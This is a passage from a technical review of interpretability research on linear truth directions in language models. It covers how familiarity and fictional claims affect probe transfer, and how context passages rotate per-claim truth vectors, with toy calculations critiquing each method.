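A small example shows that a single axis of truth could give the same result. Let the first number of an activation record truth, and the second whether the model has information about the things named. True statements sit at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1). Each detector separates one group from the other two, so with differences of means and groups of equal size we get

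$$w_{\text{true}}=(1.5,\,1),\qquad w_{\text{false}}=(-1.5,\,1),\qquad \cos=\frac{-2.25+1}{3.25}\approx-0.38$$

The two directions are far from opposite, although truth varies only along the first axis. Both detectors must reject the invented claims, so both also use the second axis, which represents whether the model recognises a claim.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) separated invented claims from fictional ones. Bikini Bottom, the undersea city of a cartoon series, probably appears many times in a model's training text, while the invented city Norminsk probably does not appear. They tested 21 models on the same three subjects. They generated some of the invented names to match the letter patterns of real names and others to match those of fictional names, so odd spelling alone could not explain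 a difference.

They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved one group, such as the fictional claims, to the "true" side and retrained the probe. They measured the share of real truths that the original probe accepted and the retrained one rejected. In the parallel prompting test, they listed 100 claims from one group before asking the model whether a true statement was correct. The table gives the median share of true statements that models stopped accepting in the prompting test.

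| Claims listed in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, and true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The probes moved far less, with shares below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word definitions. The group that caused the larger shift varied by subject. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar claims make a model's judgments less stable than familiar ones do.

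Like any probe trained on several kinds of truth, the retrained probe could score both fiction and fact high whether the model stored them together or apart, so the small shifts in the probes don't show that the two lie along one direction. The prompting result is also ambiguous. The model could answer "true", "false" or "neither true nor false", and Dies and colleagues counted the last two together. A model that starts to answer "neither" after a list of 100 invented claims is adapting to the list, and what it has stored about where a city is need not have changed.

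Kinds of truth look less alike when one kind includes claims the model has no information about. A binary probe labels some of these claims true and others false, which lowers transfer to that kind even though the claims carry no truth signal to share. Familiarity can also make kinds of truth look more alike. Dies and colleagues used the probability of a statement's key words as a rough measure of familiarity and found that true statements ranked higher than false ones on average. A probe that detects familiarity would therefore have some success on any well-known subject. The fictional claims in FLEED are about famous characters, so familiarity could explain their transfer.

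### Text that comes before the claim

The lists in Dies and colleagues' prompts changed models' verdicts but contained no information about the statements being judged. *How Context Shapes Truth* measures how relevant text changes the truth direction itself. The researchers used four chat models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and eight collections of claims with background passages, such as fact-checks or film synopses. They told each model to support and, separately, to refute each claim, with and without the passage, and recorded the activation from which the model produces its first token. They subtracted the false response's activation from the true one's to get a truth vector for each claim, then measured the angle θ between the vectors with and without the passage.

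In every model the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers, and the angle between them shrank in the middle layers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In later layers it levelled off or, for some collections, grew again, and it never reached zero. Adding the passage usually lengthened the vector, so true and false responses lay further apart.

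An angle above zero doesn't establish that the truth direction has turned. Each vector comes from a single claim and contains a good deal that has nothing to do with truth. Suppose that both vectors share a truth component of length 1, and that each also has its own unrelated part of length σ, with the two unrelated parts perpendicular to each other and to the truth component. Then

$$\cos\theta=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

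With σ = 1, the angle is 60 degrees even though the truth component is identical. Averaging over many claims before measuring the angle would remove most of this effect, but the researchers measured each claim's angle and then averaged them.

Their comparison with irrelevant text is more informative, since it includes the same kind of noise. They replaced the passage with random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, a Wikipedia extract or a passage belonging to another claim. In Llama's final layer, passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. The difference was 12 to 17 degrees in a 12-billion-parameter Mistral and at most 9 degrees in the two smaller models. Passages that agreed with what the model had learned had no such consistent effect, and in Llama they turned the vector up to 10 degrees less than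 irrelevant text did.

The angle therefore depends on whether the text agrees with the model's stored knowledge. This is reasonable if the model represents what is true given the text, because a contradicting passage changes the answer. But the labels still follow the facts of the world, so when the vector turns, an experimenter can't tell whether the model now represents truth along a different direction or has partly accepted the passage. The angle also correlated only weakly with the change in the model's preference for "True" over "False".

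In Schouten and colleagues' steering experiment, an answer's position along the direction depended on how true the premises looked, as it would have to if the direction represented logic. This gives some reason to think that the direction isn't just an effect of wording, plausibility or context.

Kinds of truth look less alike when one kind comes with its own premises. A fact about a city can be judged alone, but a syllogism or a question about a passage can only be judged from the sentences before it. When a probe trained on bare facts is tested on these, both the kind of truth and the amount of context change. A common frame, such as FLEED's request for a fact or a question asking for a verdict, makes the kinds look more alike. A fair test of facts against logic would put a neutral passage of equal length before the facts. It would also include facts preceded by a passage that contradicts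 them, so that truth in the world and truth given the text can differ for both kinds.
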